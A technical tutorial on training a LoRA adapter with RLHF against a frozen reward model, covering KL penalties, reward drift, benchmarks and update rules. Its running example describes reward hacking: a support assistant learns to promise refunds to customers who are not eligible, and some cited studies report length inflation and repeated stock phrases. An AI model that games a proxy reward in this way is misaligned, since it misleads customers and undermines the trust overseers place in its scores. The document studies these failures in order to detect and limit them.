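# Training a LoRA adapter online against a frozen reward model: the method, reward drift and over-optimisation

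## What is trained, what is frozen, and what can still drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to a task that people can judge more easily than they can specify. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict which one they would choose, and the language model then trains to score well with that network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this method to steer the style of story continuations and to produce summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

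The language model under training is the policy, which defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reward model is a network that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. One way to save resources is to freeze the reward model, so that its weights stay the same throughout the run, and train only a small add-on to the language model called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Ouyang and colleagues also finished training their reward model before they optimised a policy against it, though they note that the two steps can alternate, with new comparisons collected from the best current policy.

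### The loop

Suppose a shop that sells headphones wants an assistant to answer customers' messages. It has a language model that already writes passable replies, and a reward model trained on its support staff's comparisons of draft replies. The training program draws a batch of messages, samples several replies to each, and scores every reply with the reward model. An update rule, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the scores to make small changes to the adapter, so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The training is online because the replies always come from the current policy (the language model with its current adapter) or a very recent copy of it, never from a fixed archive.

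Training changes only the adapter, and with it the assistant's replies. The weights of the base model and the reward model are frozen. The reference policy, usually the assistant as it was before training, is also fixed, and the program uses it to measure how far the assistant has moved.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the adapter as a way around retraining every weight of a very large model. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

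$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. The number $r$ is the rank, and it is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the matrix $W_0$ has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 131,072, which is under one per cent. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the product is zero and the adapted model begins identical to the base. This happens to suit the loop well. If the base weights are those of the starting assistant, the reference policy needs no second copy in memory, because switching the adapter off gives it back.

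Even a small adapter can substantially change how the shop's assistant replies. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) finds LoRA competitive for reinforcement learning more generally.

### What a score means

The reward model learns from comparisons because people are bad at giving consistent absolute marks, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_0$, given prompt $x$, to

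$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the average surprise at the choices people made, where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A reply that scores one point higher than the other should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88%. With a one-point lead, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the shop's staff pick the higher-scoring reply and 1.31 if they pick the other.

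The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shift their scores before reinforcement learning so that the labellers' demonstrations average zero. The shop can't interpret a score of 1.4 without knowing what other replies to the same message score.

The loss is also averaged only over labelled pairs, so it doesn't directly constrain the scores of replies unlike any in the comparison data. The network extrapolates those scores, which causes much of the trouble with frozen reward models.

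### Reward minus distance

The standard measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose a customer writes that a pair of headphones died six weeks after purchase, and the shop gives refunds only within thirty days. To keep the example simple, assume there are only two possible replies. The reference policy sends repair instructions 90% of the time and promises a refund 10% of the time. After some training, the assistant sends each reply half the time. The KL divergence from the reference policy on this message is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

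The average is taken over the policy's own replies. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that measuring or optimising the KL divergence therefore requires fresh samples from the current policy, not stored replies from an earlier version. For replies of many tokens, the program sums the differences in log-probability across the tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the reward model's score is added at the end of the reply and the KL penalty is applied at each token.

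Putting the two together gives the objective that the whole run maximises:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy. Suppose the reward model gives the refund promise 2.0 and the repair instructions 1.0. The promise is now five times as likely as under the reference policy, so with $\beta = 0.1$ its penalty is $0.1 \ln 5$, or 0.16, which leaves 1.84. The repair instructions have become less likely and gain 0.06. The promise still scores much higher, so training keeps making it more likely. In a case this simple, the objective has an exact optimum, where the odds of promise to repair are the reference odds multiplied by $e^{(2.0-1.0)/\beta}$.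 Whether or not the customer is entitled to a refund, those odds come to about 2,400 to one at $\beta = 0.1$, while at $\beta = 1$ the assistant would promise a refund 23% of the time.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses the KL penalty to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where the labellers judged only style. In each case, distance from the starting model is a reasonable but loose proxy for something the program cannot measure during the run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting reward, while a small, well-aimed change can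 alter behaviour a great deal while barely raising the KL.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert quotes this alongside the popular version from the 1990s: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

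The shop's reward model relies on a correlation like this. Most of the refund requests in the staff's comparisons came from customers within the thirty-day limit, so staff usually preferred a reply that plainly granted the refund to a vaguer one. In those cases, a plain promise was a sign of good service. But training rewards the assistant for making such promises, and it starts promising refunds to customers who aren't eligible for them.

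To study this, researchers need both a proxy reward and a gold reward. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, which here comes from the frozen reward model. The gold reward stands in for the true objective, and experimenters use it only for measurement. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of responses, so they could track both rewards without paying human raters at every step. The gold reward first rose with the proxy reward. Over-optimisation began when the gold reward started to fall while the proxy reward kept rising.

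Over-optimisation also occurs when people judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises the policy's score under that model. A rising reward curve is therefore poor evidence that the assistant is getting better.

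Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, though the two are easily confused. An overfitted model has learned accidental features of a finite sample, so it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same source. Testing it on held-out examples therefore reveals the problem. Held-out customer messages would not reveal the refund problem, because the assistant would promise refunds in response to those too, and the reward model would score the promises just as highly. The shop needs an independent judge of the replies.

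More data usually reduces overfitting, but it may not be enough to keep a frozen reward model accurate as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons between responses from the starting policy. It becomes the best approximation to human judgement on those responses. Once the policy has moved, different weights would generally fit the new responses better, and training on more of the old comparisons will not find them. The argument applies only if the network cannot represent human judgement exactly. If it could, the same weights would be best for all responses, and enough data would solve the problem. I know of nobody who would assume that a network can do this for support replies, and Ackermann and colleagues do not assume it for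 preferences in general.

The two failures are still related. Gao and colleagues suggest viewing overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

### Three things called drift

People who run such training use the word "drift" for three different events, and freezing the reward model affects them very differently.

One kind of reward drift is a change in the reward model's weights. Suppose the shop retrained its reward model every night on the day's customer ratings. The same refund promise, word for word, might score 1.2 on Monday and 0.4 on Thursday, and a rise in the average score over the week could mean either that the replies had improved or that the reward model now gave the same replies higher scores. Retraining also creates a feedback loop, because the reward model shapes the policy and the policy's replies become the reward model's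 next training data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this "auto-induced distributional shift" among the hazards of training the reward model and the policy together. Freezing the reward model prevents this kind of drift. The same message and reply get the same score at step 100 and at step 5,000, so the shop can at least compare scores from different points in training.

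Policy drift is the movement of the assistant's replies away from the reference policy's, such as the rise in refund promises from 10% to 50%. Freezing the reward model does not prevent it. Some drift is needed for the assistant to improve, since a policy at zero KL from the reference is the same model the shop started with.

Reward drift is a loss of agreement between the reward model's scores and the true objective when the responses or prompts change, even though the reward model's weights do not. (*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) uses the term differently, for the way a reward model deviates from people's shared values because its preference datasets disagree.) The refund promise to the six-week customer scores 2.0 both before and after training. It was a rare reply before training, so its inflated score hardly mattered, but it is now half of what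 the assistant sends, and the average score no longer reflects the quality of the service.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a ceiling on this damage under the name "reward shift". Take the learned and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, with responses from the reference policy. Then the average error on the current policy's responses is at most

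$$C_{\mathrm{prompt}} \times C_{\mathrm{policy}} \times \varepsilon .$$

Each factor equals 1 when the distribution has not changed and grows as the new distribution puts more probability where the old one put little. For the policy, the factor is the square root of the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2$ over the reference policy's responses, at the prompt where this value is largest. If that prompt is the six-week message, raising the probability of promising the refund from 10% to 50% gives a factor of 1.67, so an error of 0.12 on the training distribution can grow to at most 0.20. If the assistant always promised the refund, the factor would be 3.16 and the error could be at most 0.38.

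The prompt factor can grow even if the assistant doesn't change. Suppose 20% of the messages in the comparison data were about billing and 80% about hardware, and the shop then launches a subscription that shifts the mix to 60% billing and 40% hardware. That shift alone gives a prompt factor of 1.41. The KL penalty compares the two policies on the same message, so it stays at zero for an unchanged assistant, whatever customers send. A shop that monitored only the KL would miss this kind of reward drift.

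These figures are upper bounds, and the actual error may be much smaller. They may also be impossible to compute in practice, since $\varepsilon$ is an error against the true reward, which preference labels do not directly reveal. The bound does show that a frozen reward model can be accurate on its training data and still allow a much larger average error later in the run.

The evidence on whether it actually goes wrong is mixed. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that a fixed reward model worsens distribution shift and reward hacking during online training, and proposes improving the reward model alongside the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a frozen reward that did not degrade. The reward was calibrated on answers from four other language models, then frozen while Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, trained against it. An answer key gave the true correctness of all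 25,600 samples in each run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. This is encouraging for tasks with right answers, but support replies mostly lack them, and a longer run or a stronger policy might have exploited the reward.

Freezing the reward model prevents the scorer from changing, but policy drift and reward drift are both still possible. How much they matter seems to depend on the task. In an early experiment, Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the original model's samples with one that they retrained 19 times as the policy moved. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy with the retrained reward model 71% of the time, and the policy with the fixed one often got facts wrong. On continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, labellers preferred the two about equally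 often.

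## Preparing the reward model and checking that it is really frozen

A frozen reward model keeps any faults it starts with, so the shop needs to look for them before the run. The shop picks a candidate model, has its support staff test it on replies from the current assistant, and reads the replies that score highest. It then loads the model into the training program and records the model's scores on a fixed set of examples. This last step is easy to skip, but it matters because several ordinary settings can change the reward during a run even if nobody retrains the model.

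### What a benchmark score predicts

Public benchmarks are the obvious place to find a candidate reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and passes if it scores the good one highest, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

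They then compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in two uses. One was best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from an unchanged language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Across 113 reward models, with N = 16, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

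The other use was reinforcement learning, and there the benchmark was much less help. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on their nine tests before training. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data. Five of the runs show the pattern:

| Reward model trained from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
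|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the best benchmark score also chose the best responses out of 16, yet PPO against it left the policy's performance almost unchanged. Among reward models from the policy's own family, trained on prompts like those in the run, one that scored 50 worked about as well as one that scored 68. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models. Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, either in the model each was trained from or in the training prompts. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward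 model instead of downloading the model. Only three of the 17 runs used a Llama Instruct reward model, so it is uncertain how much that mismatch hurts performance, though the effect persisted when they changed the KL coefficient.

Later work also finds that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to how well it works in training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold reward model. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts, the correlation was negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own ranking of reward models and the results of training against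 them with PPO. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.14. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation among the top models on the original RewardBench.

One reason for the weak link is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores three replies 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 in the right order has perfect accuracy, but the differences give training almost no signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound that grows as the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses shrinks. If that variance falls by a factor of a thousand, the bound rises tenfold. The same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all, so a benchmark that leaves out the policy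 can't show whether the reward model suits it. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without separating the replies any better, so the shop should put candidates on a common scale before comparing them.

Some errors do more harm than others. Roughly speaking, an update makes a reply more likely only if its score is above the policy's average for that message. Suppose the average is 1.2, and the reward model gives a vague reply 0.6 and a better one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but the update wouldn't have made either reply more likely. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy that ignores such mistakes. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, although its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. It can also ignore a harmful mistake, because if the better reply was the best one available,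 scoring it at 0.4 makes it harder for the policy to improve.

Higher accuracy can even coincide with worse training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that write out which of two stories is better instead of scoring each one. They saved one judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a story-writing policy. A larger learned judge rated the policy trained with the version that had 79.2% accuracy on held-out pairs above the one trained with a later version that had 82.3%. The policies were trained with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs, so the result may not carry over to a reward model that gives scores. *R-Align* (2026), which also studied judges that write their verdicts, found a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on one benchmark and results after training.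 The correlation was 0.95 for a measure that also checked the judge's reasons.

A benchmark is good enough for the shop to rule out poor candidates, but not to choose between two decent ones that differ by only a few points.

### Testing on the assistant's own replies

During training, the reward model scores only the assistant's replies to messages in the training set. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy on other prompts and other models' responses can therefore mislead. A more relevant test is to take 300 of the shop's messages, sample two replies to each from the starting assistant, and have staff pick the better one without seeing the scores. If the reward model agrees with staff on 75% of the pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points. A second person should judge some of the same pairs, since the reward model is unlikely to agree with staff more often than they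 agree with each other.

The shop can use the same messages to check how widely the scores vary, by sampling eight replies to each message and computing the standard deviation of their scores. The assistant will learn very little from a message whose eight replies all score about the same, however accurate the reward model is.

Neither test shows what happens when replies are selected for high reward. To find out, the shop can sample 64 replies to each message and read only the highest-scoring one. The starting assistant promises the six-week customer a refund 10% of the time, so someone reading random replies might put the promise down to chance. Among 64 replies, at least one will almost certainly promise a refund, and because the reward model scores that promise above repair instructions, it will come top nearly every time, which makes the problem easy to notice.

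The check should also cover surface features that the reward model may favour, such as length. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient RLHF* that the most up-voted answers in their Stack Exchange data were longer on average, which led to trivial reward models, and their policies often learned to repeat their answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making outputs longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Plotting score against length takes a few minutes and would reveal a strong preference for longer answers. Stock phrases need checking too, since in one setting that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94% of the outputs from the highest-rated policy began with the same line.

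If the winning replies are bad, the shop can collect comparisons on replies like them, retrain the reward model and repeat the test before freezing it. The test can miss rare replies that training later makes common. A reply that the starting assistant gives once in a hundred times has a 47% chance of appearing among 64 samples, and one that it gives once in a thousand times has a 6% chance. Reading the top replies can reveal faults, but the results of Malik and colleagues suggest not ranking candidate reward models by their best-of-N performance, since the model that did best on that measure was among the worst for PPO.

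### One base model in several roles

A standard PPO run keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come from a partly written reply. In Hydra-RLHF, Santacroce and colleagues use one set of base weights for all four. They first train a model with two output heads, one to predict the next token and one to give a score, and then add two LoRA adapters. The model is the policy when the first adapter is on and the critic when the second is on. With both off, it is the reference policy or the reward model, depending on which head the program reads.

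On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the memory for model weights to 15.9 gigabytes per GPU, from 53.2 for LoRA training with four separate copies. Total memory hardly changed, because the researchers used the freed memory for batches four times as large. The time per sample fell from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds.

The shop can use a variant in which the reward model has an adapter of its own, trained on the staff's comparisons and then frozen:

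| Role | Adapter switched on | Output | Trained during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy adapter | Next-token probabilities | Yes |
| Reference policy | None | Next-token probabilities | No |
| Reward model | Reward adapter | Score head | No |

At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so three separate copies would take 42. A rank-16 adapter on four 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrices in each of 32 layers has 16.8 million entries and takes about 34 megabytes. The score head is a single row of 4,096 numbers. The shared layout therefore needs a little over 14 gigabytes for all three roles, before counting the working memory for training. Some update rules also need a critic, which would add another small adapter.

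Sharing base weights also gives the reward model the same lineage and tokenizer as the policy. Given the PPO results above, that may be as useful as the memory savings. But it rules out most ready-made reward models, which come with their own base weights. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, kept a separate reward model and put it on a second GPU with the reference policy, but that GPU was idle much of the time. Hydra-RLHF's joint training can also reduce quality in small models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Hydra version had an average win rate of 55.5% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, against 50.7% for ordinary LoRA training, but on a 1.3-billion-parameter model it had 52.3% against 56.6%.

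### How a frozen reward can still change

A serious risk of the shared layout is that the program may leave the policy adapter on while it computes scores. The reward then depends on the weights that training is changing. A test at the start won't reveal the mistake, because a new LoRA adapter has no effect on scores until the first update. The shop should fill a throwaway policy adapter with random numbers, run the normal scoring code, and confirm that the scores are the same as before.

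Merging causes a similar problem. Some programs add the policy adapter's change to the base weights to speed up sampling, then subtract it afterwards. If the program scores replies before subtracting, the reward model and the reference policy have both changed. One symptom is that the measured KL drops to zero, because the reference is now the current policy. Even a correct subtraction can leave small errors in 16-bit arithmetic that can build up over thousands of merges. The remedy is to sample from a separate merged copy, or to restore the base from a clean copy. Checksums of the base weights, the reward adapter and the score head, taken before the run and at intervals during it, should match exactly.

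If the starting assistant is a base model plus an adapter from earlier fine-tuning, the shop should permanently merge that adapter before training the reward adapter, then train the reward adapter on the merged model. Otherwise, a merge before the run would leave the reward adapter on weights it wasn't trained with.

Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training to reduce overfitting. Sun and colleagues, for instance, applied 10% dropout to the layers they tuned. Switching a shared model into training mode can also turn on dropout in the reward adapter, so the same reply gets a different score each time. Scoring one batch twice is enough to catch this.

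The chat template is the fixed text and markers that a program puts around the customer's message and the reply. Score heads usually use the network's state at the last token, so a missing end marker, an extra line break or a new system prompt can shift every score. The shop should save the exact token IDs for a few examples and compare them with those the training program feeds to the reward model. This check won't catch a template that was wrong from the start, so the shop should also compare the scores with those from the code that trained the reward model.

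Numerical precision matters most when scores are close. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so scores of 1.404 and 1.409 both become 1.406. Computing the score head in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this final rounding. Batch size and padding can also change scores slightly, and scoring the same examples alone and in mixed batches shows by how much.

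The shop can catch most of these faults with a probe set of perhaps 200 fixed pairs of messages and replies. The set should include staff replies, ordinary replies from the starting assistant, the winners from the 64-sample test, and a few odd cases, such as an empty reply or a very long one. The training program scores the set before the run, after the first few updates, and then about every hundred steps. It must do this inside the live process, using the same code that scores training replies, because a freshly loaded copy of the reward model would give unchanged scores even if the policy adapter were contaminating the real ones.

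The raw scores should stay the same within a tolerance set from repeated scoring before the run. If those repeats differ by at most 0.004, a limit of 0.01 would be reasonable. The program should check the largest difference, since increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. Comparing whole training runs can't replace this check. Shang and colleagues found that runs with the same random seed could end differently because of small variations in GPU arithmetic. In one setting, about half of the runs learned the task and the other half failed.

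### Running normalisation

The probe set can miss changes in the training signal because it checks only raw scores. Many programs rescale these scores to a convenient range by subtracting a running mean of recent scores and dividing by their running standard deviation. As the mean and standard deviation change, the same raw score can produce a different training signal.

Take the six-week customer again. The raw scores are 1.0 for repair instructions and 2.0 for the refund promise throughout the run. As the assistant learns, its replies in general score higher and more alike, so the running mean rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.5:

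| Reply | Raw score | Step 100 (mean 0.5, s.d. 1.0) | Step 2,000 (mean 1.5, s.d. 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair instructions | 1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Refund promise | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If the program uses these numbers directly to weight its updates, repair instructions become more likely when sampled at step 100 and less likely when sampled at step 2,000. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the sign of a reply's weight alone sets the direction of that reply's part of the update. The change of sign mostly averages out over many samples, because subtracting the same number from every reply's score favours none of them. The moving mean therefore affects the noise in the updates more than their direction.

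The change in the standard deviation does matter, because it has doubled the difference between the two replies' scaled rewards while the KL penalty has stayed the same size. This has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so it loosens the limit on the shop's assistant even though the shop hasn't changed any setting or reward weight. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum is to promise a refund 23% of the time under the scaling at step 100, and 45% of the time under the scaling at step 2,000.

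Running normalisation also hides trends in the reward curve, because the normalised average stays near zero whether the raw scores are rising or falling. The program should therefore log the raw scores as well, along with the mean and standard deviation it used. If it restarts, it has to restore those two numbers or the scale will jump.

A simpler approach is to estimate the mean and standard deviation once, on the starting assistant's replies, and then freeze them along with the reward model. Normalising each batch separately, as Shang and colleagues did to compare reward models with different scales, makes the scale move again. Normalising within a group of replies to the same message, which some update rules do by design, has the same effect.

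## Turning reward scores into adapter updates

The frozen reward model gives each reply a single number, and the training program has to turn that number into a change to the adapter. No gradient passes through the reward model. The program treats the score as a constant that sets how strongly to raise or lower the reply's probability. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO method described below, writes the gradients of many training methods in one form, as an average over tokens of

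$$c(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights and $c$ is a coefficient. A positive coefficient makes a token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The methods differ in which replies they use and in how they compute $c$.

The example of the customer whose headphones died after six weeks, extended to more than two kinds of reply, shows how the rules differ. Suppose the program samples four replies from the reference policy: a refund promise (score 2.0), repair instructions (1.0), a request for the order number (0.5) and a blunt refusal to help (−1.5). The shop would prefer the repair instructions, but no update rule can recover that preference from these scores. All four rules below make the refund promise more likely, but by very different amounts.

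### Imitating the best reply

The simplest rule samples $n$ replies, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the policy to imitate it with the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x), \qquad y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{i} r(x, y_i).$$

In the example, the refund promise gets a weight of 1 and the other three replies get 0. The rule uses only the ranking of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter, and any supervised fine-tuning program can run it. But it discards three quarters of the samples, so the blunt refusal becomes less likely only because the probabilities must sum to 1.

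This loss has no term that keeps the policy near the reference, and repeated rounds move it quickly. In the earlier, simpler case, the assistant either promises a refund (10% of the time) or sends repair instructions, and the promise always scores higher. The best of four replies is then a promise 34% of the time. If the policy learns to match that rate, the figure rises to 81% after a second round with fresh samples and 99.9% after a third. The shop can only limit this by using fewer rounds or a smaller $n$.

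*DeepSeekMath* compared an offline and an online version of a similar rule on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Both kept correct answers rather than those a reward model ranked first. The offline version imitated samples from the starting model, while the online version imitated samples from the current policy. The online version worked about as well early in training and clearly better later, once the two models' answers had diverged.

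### The KL-penalised optimum

The other rules are easier to understand with a target in view, namely the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it in a few lines. For one message, write the objective as a sum over all possible replies, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

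$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \lambda\Big(1-\sum_y \pi(y)\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ leaves a factor that depends on the reply and another that is the same for all replies. The shared factor only makes the probabilities sum to 1, so

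$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. The reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor. A reply with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability at the optimum, however high its score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

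The same algebra shows what any other policy loses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof line by line that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

With only two possible replies and $\beta = 1$, the best achievable value is $\log Z = 1.16$, reached when the assistant promises refunds 23% of the time. The starting assistant promises them 10% of the time and has a value of 1.10. An assistant that promises them 50% of the time has overshot the best rate, and its value is 0.99. By this measure it is worse than the starting assistant, even though its average reward is higher, at 1.5 rather than 1.1.

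### Weighting replies by exp(reward/β)

The program can't list every possible reply, so it can't compute $\pi^*$ directly. But it can sample from the reference policy and give more weight to replies that $\pi^*$ favours. Fan shows why this works. The divergence from the target to the trained policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

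and the expectation is the ordinary imitation objective with each reply weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. This method is called reward-weighted regression. In practice, the program can estimate $Z(x)$ from the group of sampled replies, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Without the division, a message whose replies all happened to score three points higher would count 20 times as much at $\beta = 1$.

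For the four replies, the weights at $\beta = 1$ are 0.62, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.02. At $\beta = 0.25$ they are 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 and 0.00, so the rule does little more than imitate the best reply. The effective number of replies in the weighted average, commonly measured as $1/\sum w_i^2$, falls from 2.2 to 1.04.

Four samples approximate the target well only when $\beta$ is fairly large. In the two-reply case at $\beta = 1$, the exact optimum is a 23% refund rate, while the average target from groups of four is 18%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact optimum is above 99.9%, but the average target from groups of four is only 34%, because two thirds of the groups contain no refund promise. With 64 samples per message, the average target is 23% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. A small group therefore limits how far one round can move the policy, which may help when the reward model is unreliable.

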